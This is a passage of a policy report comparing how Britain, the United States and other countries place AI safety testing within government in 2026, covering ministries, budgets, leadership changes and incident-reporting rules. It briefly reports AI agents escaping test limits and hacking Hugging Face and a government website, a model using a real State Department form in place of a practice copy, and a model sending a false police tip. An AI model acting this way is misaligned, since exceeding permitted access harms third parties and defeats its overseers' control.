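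In February 2026 Narayan was a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest grade of minister, with the title Minister for AI Opportunities, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In July he became Minister for Artificial Intelligence and began to attend cabinet. DSIT's secretary of state had already answered for AI in cabinet, along with much else, before Narayan said that AI was "now at the UK Cabinet's table". The change gave cabinet a minister dedicated to AI, but he has no department of his own and only attends cabinet, whereas the secretary of state was a full member who ran a department.

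### Two judgements from the same think tank

The Institute for Government criticised the end of DSIT and praised the new centre of government. Dunlop argued that ending DSIT meant losing focus and expertise, and that the department had just got through the disruption of being created. She said that if Burnham doubted it worked well, he should have backed it.

She also saw a weakness in Narayan's new job. He works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, but neither contains the Government Digital Service, which had absorbed i.AI, the government's own AI incubator. So the minister who promises to spread AI through the public sector does not run the unit with the most direct experience of doing it. Dunlop added that the Government Digital Service had struggled to carry out digital reform when it was in the Cabinet Office, where being close to the prime minister had not been enough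 to make other departments change.

Her colleague Thomas welcomed the new office in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*. He thought the prime minister's own staff had too little power, but he wanted the centre to keep only the work that no other part of government could do. A cabinet committee on AI would qualify, since only the prime minister can chair one with full authority, but a testing laboratory probably would not, since DSIT had hosted one for almost three years. Thomas does not discuss the institute, but his principle suggests that the government could have moved AI strategy to the centre and left the testers elsewhere.

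Thomas also complained that the reform looked like rebranding because a reduced Cabinet Office survived beside the new office. Official descriptions of where the AI Security Institute sits in government show some of this confusion. The government's first announcement placed it in the Cabinet Office. The announcement two days later placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which the government counts as part of the wider Cabinet Office family. In December 2026, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, more than four months after Burnham had abolished that department.

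### Losing and recovering American models

Britain has no major developer of advanced AI, so the institute depends on American companies for the models it tests. That supply failed twice in 2026, once before the move and once after.

On 12 June, while DSIT was still responsible, the Trump administration issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models from everyone except American citizens. The US Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile.

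On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the British institute first. The institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated this but could not confirm it. According to The Indian Express, the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

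Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days. In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited talks with the American government for the access. He was cautious about how long it would last, because Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology".

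The two episodes offer little evidence that an office near the prime minister negotiates better with the White House than a technology department does. The June restriction lasted 18 days under DSIT, and the September one lasted 17 days under the Cabinet Office. Washington shut out foreigners in general in June and singled out British testers in September, but in both cases the decisions to cut and restore access were American. Neither DSIT nor the Cabinet Office gave the institute a legal right to test any model sold in Britain, which could have reduced this dependence a little.

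### New leaders, new money and slower answers

The institute's leadership changed soon after the move. Henry de Zoete was its director by early September. Later that month Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister, for what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances. She remained vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser for Burnham. Nothing suggests that Leung gave up the posts because of the reorganisation, but for a time nobody both worked on the tests daily and formally advised the prime minister, as she had under DSIT.

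Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee had asked in July, around the time of the break-up, so the reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, though a busy institute could have neglected the letter under any department.

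Three days earlier, Onwurah had written to Narayan about a more serious matter. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary promises were still enough. The questions concerned the same gaps that DSIT's ministers had defended as deliberate policy.

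The strongest sign of new political weight came on 24 October, when the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers also planned to fund AI tools that look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

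The extra £120 million was a large increase for a small institute, probably worth around two years of its spending. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That puts the British institute's budget at about $80 million a year.

### The last days of November

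In the last full week of November, a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told members of Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools. On Saturday 28 November he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street says he asked both what they were finding in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do.

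The institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him their four-page letter the following day. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They thought this had come "a lot closer in recent months", because companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models. The Straits Times also quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will work on much more capable systems.

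Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests, which had shown that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Burnham used the letter on 30 November when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. He also announced the AI cabinet committee and made AI safety Britain's main goal for 2027, when it leads the G20.

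He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. It would set four aims. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

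The institute will write much of the detail, since Downing Street has asked it to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries. He admitted that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit, but his plan for the meantime relied on requests to companies. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should instead consider making transparency a condition of doing business there.

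The firmer measures dealt with cyber-attacks. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack on the benefits department and a rapid review of every department's defences. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and some IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would help Britain withstand a dangerous AI system, but they would not require its developer to test it or make it safer.

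### Before and after

The indicators of political weight mostly rose after July 2026, and those of technical depth show no clear trend.

| Indicator | Under DSIT, to July 2026 | Under the Cabinet Office, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: voice in cabinet | A secretary of state with AI among many duties, and a junior AI minister | An AI minister who attends cabinet and also works in the business department |
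| Weight: the prime minister's time | Sunak's taskforce and summit; later an adviser who also worked at the institute | Burnham's calls to company heads; a cabinet committee that he will chair |
| Weight: money for AI testing, cyber defences and related protection | £200 million at the last Spending Review | Another £500 million in the October Budget, according to 10 Downing Street |
| Weight: legal power over developers | None | None |
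| Depth: tests | More than 30 models by October 2025; a public report on two years of results | Tests of the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon |
| Depth: access before release | Early access to Mythos and Fable; an 18-day American ban on foreign users in June | No early access to Mythos 5.1; a 17-day interruption; access again in October |
| Depth: senior staff | An interim director from GCHQ; Leung as full-time chief technology officer | Two directors; Leung as vice-chair |

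### Did the move cause the change?

Burnham gave AI safety much more of his time in November than in July, but the timing does not suggest that the new ministry was the main reason. The AI Taskforce and the institute had both been in his own office since the summer. If their position alone had been enough to hold his attention, he should have focused on safety earlier. His statement at the taskforce's launch was about growth, industry and public services, and did not mention safety. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports the Financial Times's judgment that AI was "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office.

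Burnham's interest grew as incidents accumulated. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that companies were "gambling with our lives". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* links Burnham's comments that month to such warnings. News then broke that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. The PHP shutdowns came in October, and in November the National Cyber Security Centre received reports of more AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined. Tom Ough concluded on the website UnHerd that it had taken the attack on the benefits department and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

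In the last week of November, Burnham called Amodei and Hassabis after the cyber-attack, and the institute's letter is dated after those calls. Downing Street says Burnham was also talking to the institute in those days, so its staff may have briefed him before they wrote. But the letter itself cannot have prompted the calls, and the prime minister was already alarmed when it reached him.

Sunak's record is even stronger evidence against the move, because he gave AI safety a summit, a taskforce and an institute while a technology department was responsible for it. A prime minister who cares about an issue can take it up whichever department handles it, and Leung's two jobs show that Downing Street could have direct contact with the testers without taking over the institute. Britain's G20 presidency would also have given Burnham his international platform whichever ministry led on AI safety.

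A weaker but more plausible claim is that the move helped the government act faster once events had raised the alarm. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on a Sunday, and he quoted them in Parliament the next day. An AI minister was in the cabinet when the Treasury settled the October budget, and the institute received £120 million. A junior minister at DSIT would have had to persuade his own secretary of state first. But in the same month Britain got a new prime minister, put a new AI minister in the cabinet and moved the institute, so the effects of these changes are very hard to separate. An internal record of how the institute won the money, or of advice that reached Burnham sooner than it would have through DSIT, would be better evidence than the sequence of dates.

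Legal power, the indicator least affected by a prime minister's mood, did not change. DSIT relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and the Cabinet Office still did in December 2026, after months of incidents. Burnham has proposed independent checks as an international principle but has not yet proposed a British law requiring them. Greater political weight has so far brought money and diplomacy, but no new duties for the companies that build the models.

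### Promotion and safety at the centre

Burnham kept AI promotion and safety together when he moved the work from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. DSIT had supported the AI industry while hosting the institute. In the Cabinet Office, the taskforce's stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and the new cabinet committee is meant to realise AI's opportunities and manage it safely.

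The same people are also responsible for both AI safety and economic growth. Narayan is responsible for the institute in the Cabinet Office and is a minister in the business department, which promotes innovative firms. Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce and the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a plan to develop the economy between the two cities. Officials had both responsibilities before the move too. When Leung stepped back, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones.

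Burnham distanced the institute from one source of conflict by moving support for science and new technology firms to the business department. But the reorganisation may have strengthened another, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible for getting civil servants to use AI, often from the companies whose models the institute tests. A critical test result could delay the office's own programme as well as embarrass a company.

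Responsibility for adoption may also make officials more careful, since a government that relies on a model has good reason to want its faults found before it signs a contract. Once thousands of civil servants are using the model, though, the same officials may prefer to hear that a fault is minor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to take charge of public-sector deployment, mainly to avoid overstretching its technical staff. Separating testing from deployment would also let testers report a fault without defending an earlier decision to buy the product.

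## What happened in the United States as the lead passed between departments?

Unlike Britain, which moved its testing institute together with its AI strategy, the United States left its institute in the Department of Commerce and changed who set policy above it. Donald Trump gave the lead on AI to a White House adviser at the start of his second term and then, in October 2026, to the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies. By November, some of the institute's officials were also reporting informally to the White House.

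### The institute at Commerce

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023. Within days, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency founded in 1901. NIST keeps the official time and sets measurement standards, but it does not regulate companies. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) credits it with American standards for encryption, mobile phones and the internet. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

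NIST also set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on how to measure AI safety. It began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners and grew to about 280 members. NIST published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, so outsiders had little to judge it by under either president.

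Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office. In another order, he told his special adviser for AI and crypto to review, with his science and national security advisers, everything agencies had done under Biden's order. In 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and made AI innovation and adoption its new goals. Some of the safety work has continued, since the consortium's six working groups still include one on risks and one on chemical and biological security.

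The Commerce centre was soon renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably to comply with an order Trump issued on 29 September 2026. The order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually keep that term for AI far more capable than people, but the order applies it to AI in general. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, found officials at the space agency NASA racing to comply.

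### An adviser without an agency

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was Trump's first White House adviser on AI, and his brief also covered cryptocurrency. He gave up the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Trump did not name another AI adviser until October.

The administration kept making AI policy during those months. In May the Department of War (Trump's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. It created Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate repairs to software weaknesses, and the White House (2026) added that the Treasury was working with banks on weaknesses in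 their software. The order's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), says the government should work with innovators rather than stifle them, and calls for getting the "best and safest tech" into use quickly.

Trump therefore continued to deal with AI while the adviser's post was vacant. His own interest probably mattered more than the post. But most of this activity concerned military use and defence against hackers. It did little about models that act against their developers' instructions, the part of AI safety that a dedicated adviser might have pressed.

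### Three heads in four months

The Commerce centre's leadership was less stable than the policy above it. In April 2026 Commerce hired Collin Burns as director, and he left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, so excluding former employees would considerably shrink the pool of qualified directors.

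Chris Fall became the centre's director a week after that report. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In June, while Commerce was enforcing export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fall was behind the talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which cites a Politico report. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official told reporters Commerce had always regarded the appointment as temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in November.

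The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, though it still tested advanced models, some of them before release. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Without published reports, nobody outside government can check whether the centre kept its technical expertise through the departures.

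### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside reviews of their work. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

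Clayton shares the leadership with three vice chairs. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes the division of work they agreed on at the first meeting.

| Task | Lead | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the White House accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of national intelligence; national cyber director |
| Incident reporting and response | Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering at the Defense Department |
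| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices |
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council |

Nobody in the table works for Commerce, which employs the government's main AI testers. Trump put the director of the intelligence services in charge of the force, but it is a White House committee, and its tasks went to officials from across government. Its main power is to convene those officials and make recommendations, so it is a little misleading to say that the intelligence services now lead on AI safety.

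The charter gives the force a narrow role. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the charter relies mainly on industry to manage risk. The force is to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to suggest improvements that agencies could make with their existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it may consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report such incidents. The force's report to Trump must cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

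The force has 120 days to finish its report, which is due on 1 February 2027 if the count starts from Trump's announcement on 4 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the force formally adopted its charter, which makes the deadline 12 February. The White House can extend the force's life or transfer its functions to an agency, so responsibility for AI policy could soon move again.

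### Clayton and the risk of not being first

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, from 2017 to 2021 and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He was also new to intelligence when Trump gave him the AI job. Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026) notes that he had been director of national intelligence, a post that coordinates 18 organisations, only since August.

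His stated priority is American leadership. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. He argued that falling behind increases the dangers from adversaries and that being in front makes a country better able to deal with them. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that in September he had rejected a pause in development because other countries would carry on.

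The argument is strongest for dangers from a rival. If China had much better hacking systems, American hospitals and power companies would be worse off, whatever rules applied in California. The argument is weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because the leading country would face that danger first and have the least time to prepare. The priority on staying ahead also puts pressure on officials who find a fault shortly before release, because a delay is seen as losing ground to rivals.

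Supporters think the two aims fit together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, called the case for the force clear. He wants the United States to lead in identifying new threats and safety risks, a different race from building the strongest model. He thinks self-regulation can work but needs government involvement. The conservative site RedState, in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), described Clayton's job as balancing the need to keep America ahead against the need to work out whether the technology can be contained.

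Democrats objected more to the weakness of the arrangement than to Clayton. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or was a public relations exercise. Clayton's own examples partly support their complaint. He has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk, but Congress gave both agencies powers over companies by law, and the force has no such law behind it.

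Clayton's training as a regulator may still be useful. He talks about AI incidents in terms of who is responsible for them. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This leaves a company little room to blame an accident on its system acting independently.

### What the force did next

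The force's first case involved an Anthropic model under test that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic reported the episode itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

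At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force asked the president's science council to study three groups of risks: cyber-attacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. Two days later, Clayton said the force was considering compulsory incident reports. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he told an interviewer.

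On 16 October three standing agencies, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the most technical document of that week, a set of voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. The definition includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by a hostile person manipulating the agent. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, and they advise companies to preserve evidence and find the root cause before restarting a system.

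This is good evidence against the fear that security ministries will reduce AI safety to crime and hostile attacks. The NSA, an intelligence agency, endorsed a definition in which the AI system is the source of the danger. The Justice Department was closer to the stereotype. In November it set up a task force to work with Clayton's, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

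A second Anthropic incident shows that requiring immediate disclosure may achieve little. One of the company's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a duty to report on discovery would have saved little time, but a duty to monitor test systems might have saved two months.

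The force's aim of learning from incidents also conflicts with its aim of punishing them. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and when the engineers knew, would be valuable to a prosecutor. Michael's committee is meant to collect early warnings from the companies, while Ferguson's deals with law enforcement. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would act on wrongdoing. Companies may therefore write cautious reports unless the government limits how investigators can use them.

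### The testers and the White House

As Clayton's force started work, other officials were taking over supervision of the Commerce centre. The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

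In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither cites a legal basis for the arrangement, but both suggest that the centre's officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross rather than to Clayton. Clayton chairs the force but does not directly manage the people best able to tell him whether a model is dangerous.

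Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving the work to non-partisan or bipartisan experts. Commerce also had this problem, because promoting American business is one of its main purposes. But a White House that has promised to keep America first, and that relies on a voluntary accord with the companies, has at least as much reason to dislike a bad test result.

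The move is hard to blame for the lack of publications, because Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, before the transfer of staff. But Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre since about April, so the publications may have stopped because of Commerce, the White House or the frequent changes of director.

### The homes proposed in Congress

Members of Congress have argued since 2024 about where AI oversight should sit. In April of that year Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing extreme risks, by which they meant AI that helps with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. It offered four possible homes:

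- a committee of existing agencies, similar to the one that reviews foreign investment, which could draw on expertise from across government;
- Commerce, which had NIST for technical standards and the Bureau of Industry and Security for export controls;
- the Energy Department, which had supercomputers, national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets;
- a new agency, because the risks did not fit neatly within any existing department's remit.

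The four senators, with Maggie Hassan, settled on Commerce in a bill that December, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The act would create a programme to test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of human control. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, and those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department's laboratories already handle classified work on nuclear weapons, so they could test for dangers too sensitive to describe in public. They have less experience with consumer software that changes every few weeks.

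The legal duty in the bill matters more than which department runs the programme. A programme at Commerce with the same power to stop a release would have far more influence than a voluntary one at Energy. Representative Jay Obernolte has made a more modest proposal to establish the Commerce centre in law as a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but would not by itself require companies to submit models.

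By October 2026 Congress had not passed a law that broadly regulates AI. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new members may be more receptive. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, partly because Republicans such as Hawley also want action. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, who favours strong AI legislation, expects that to be very difficult for strict rules but sees a chance for compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection.

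States have moved faster. California already requires reports of some critical safety incidents, and in November a panel chosen by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting the deadline for these reports from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also recommended independent audits and a power to shut down dangerous systems when a company refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Newsom said California was filling a gap left by Washington, a contrast he has reason to emphasise because many people expect him to run for president.

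### What followed the president's attention

AI reached the top of the American government in 2026. Trump hosted the companies' leaders, signed orders on the subject and put cabinet members on a task force that answers to him. But the centre's budget had not visibly increased by the end of November, when the Associated Press (2026) still put it at about $10 million a year. The institute had received the same amount for 2024/25, under Biden. Inflation has slightly reduced its value since then, while the models have become much more capable and take more work to test.

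Staffing at the centre seems to have worsened. It lost two directors and other staff, and the White House planned to take three of its senior people. The three may be more useful there, close to the decisions, but their absence will hurt a small testing body. The force could draw on large agencies such as the NSA and the Defense Department, so the government may have gained expertise that does not appear in the centre's budget.

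Federal rules for AI developers were still voluntary in the autumn of 2026. The accord, the October practices and the centre's tests all depend on companies' consent. The firmest federal action of the year was the June export control directive against Anthropic. Commerce, supposedly the weaker department, had the legal power to issue it. The directive restricted who could use the models and did not require them to be safer, but it shows that a ministry with the right statute can act faster than a task force with better access to the president.

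### The department or the president?

The American record separates the influence of the department from that of the president better than the British one does, because several of the changes happened while the institute stayed at the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump. Under Biden, the institute had "safety" in its name and worked under an order on safe AI. It lost both under Trump, and the White House intervened in the department to remove a director. The change of president is therefore a likelier cause than the choice of department.

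The small budget is harder to blame on Trump. It was no larger under Biden, who supported the institute's mission, and Congress, which controls federal spending, did not raise it under either president. A department with more influence in Congress might have secured more money. The Energy Department's supporters could reasonably make that case for it, but no one has tried giving it the lead.

Clayton's appointment changed the leadership but left the policy much as it was. The charter favors self-regulation, which matches what Trump had promised before he named anyone. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. An intelligence chief or commerce secretary who wanted binding rules would have had to persuade him first. Clayton may still recommend mandatory incident reports, and Trump's response would be a fair test of how much influence the new chair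 has.

Burnham and Trump both moved their governments' AI testers closer to their own offices in 2026. The British institute received another £120 million within about three months of the move, while the American centre's budget had not changed two months after Clayton's appointment. The comparison is limited because two months is a short time, and Britain moved a whole institute while the White House took only a few officials. Still, moving testers closer to the head of government seems to increase their funding mainly when that leader wants to spend money on safety.

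## Which other ministries lead AI safety, and what does each make of it?

Most governments still keep AI safety in ministries for technology or industry, and have not followed Britain or the United States. The table covers ten jurisdictions. Each row describes the arrangement in the year shown, which may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Who leads | Who tests or evaluates | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
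| France | A defence and security secretariat under the prime minister, with the economy ministry | INESIA, a grouping of four state bodies | 2026 |
| Japan | A cabinet headquarters chaired by the prime minister | AI Safety Institute, in an agency of the economy ministry | 2025 |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | 2025 |
| Singapore | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | A university centre that acts as the AI safety institute | 2025 |
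| Canada | Industry department, with a Minister for Artificial Intelligence | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2025 |
| Germany | Digital ministry | No dedicated institute; the interior ministry's cybersecurity office studies AI security | 2025 |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research bodies | 2025 |
| China | Several bodies at home; the foreign ministry in much of the diplomacy | A network of universities and state institutes | 2025 |
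| Australia | Industry department | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | 2025 |
| European Commission | The directorate for digital technology | The AI Office, inside that directorate | 2025 |

Technology bodies lead in South Korea, Singapore, Germany, India and the European Commission. Industry departments lead in Canada and Australia, and Japan's testers work under an industry department. France is the only case where a security office shares the lead. No finance or foreign ministry leads in any of the ten cases, though both kinds of ministry worked on parts of AI safety in 2026.

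In October 2025, South Korea also raised the rank of AI safety without moving it to another ministry, by making its science minister a deputy prime minister. The promotion put the minister above most of the cabinet, and the ministry kept its engineers. It is still unclear whether the higher rank will bring more money for safety rather than for the AI industry.

Ministries' powers and staff help explain why each sees a new problem in terms of its existing work. A cybersecurity agency that hears a new model is dangerous will look for attacks, because it has staff who understand them and the power to inspect networks. A central bank will ask whether payments could stop. Officials in both places may understand the other dangers well, but they give them lower priority because they have no means of addressing them.

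### Security: the French institute

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Two government bodies lead it, according to LNE (2025), the national testing and measurement laboratory and a member of the institute. One is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The other is the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which helps French companies grow.

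INESIA brings together four organisations without a new legal structure, according to Campus France. They are LNE, ANSSI (the cybersecurity agency), Inria (the computer science institute) and PEReN (a state centre of expertise on digital regulation). LNE alone had worked on measuring AI for more than fifteen years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations. France could therefore give the lead to a security office without moving the specialists. Each member will probably put its own work first, though, since none exists mainly to serve INESIA.

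The institute took a year to publish a programme. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, and the first group supports regulation. INESIA will give evaluation tools to the sixteen or more national regulators that enforce the European Union's AI Act. It will also build an open-source library for checking software that detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. ANSSI leads a project on the cybersecurity of AI products, which draws on the defence ministry's AI agency. The project catalogues known attacks and ways to limit them, and will develop penetration tests for outside auditors to run.

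Another group deals with what the AI Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. Its members want to counterbalance the developers' own risk assessments. They plan to pick out the most useful research, evaluate ways to reduce risk and build test datasets, and then do the same for AI agents. The remaining projects include open competitions on particular evaluation tasks and shared computing equipment for tests.

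LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important results. It also noted that outsiders generally had to accept the developers' judgement on the most serious dangers, such as offensive hacking and nuclear, biological or chemical threats. A security office should be best placed to examine these dangers. Yet a year after its launch, INESIA was still planning how to study them, while the British institute, which is part of a technology department, was already testing models.

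France has since added some research capacity. In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The funding is useful for researchers but small compared with the British institute's budget.

### Secrecy and social harms

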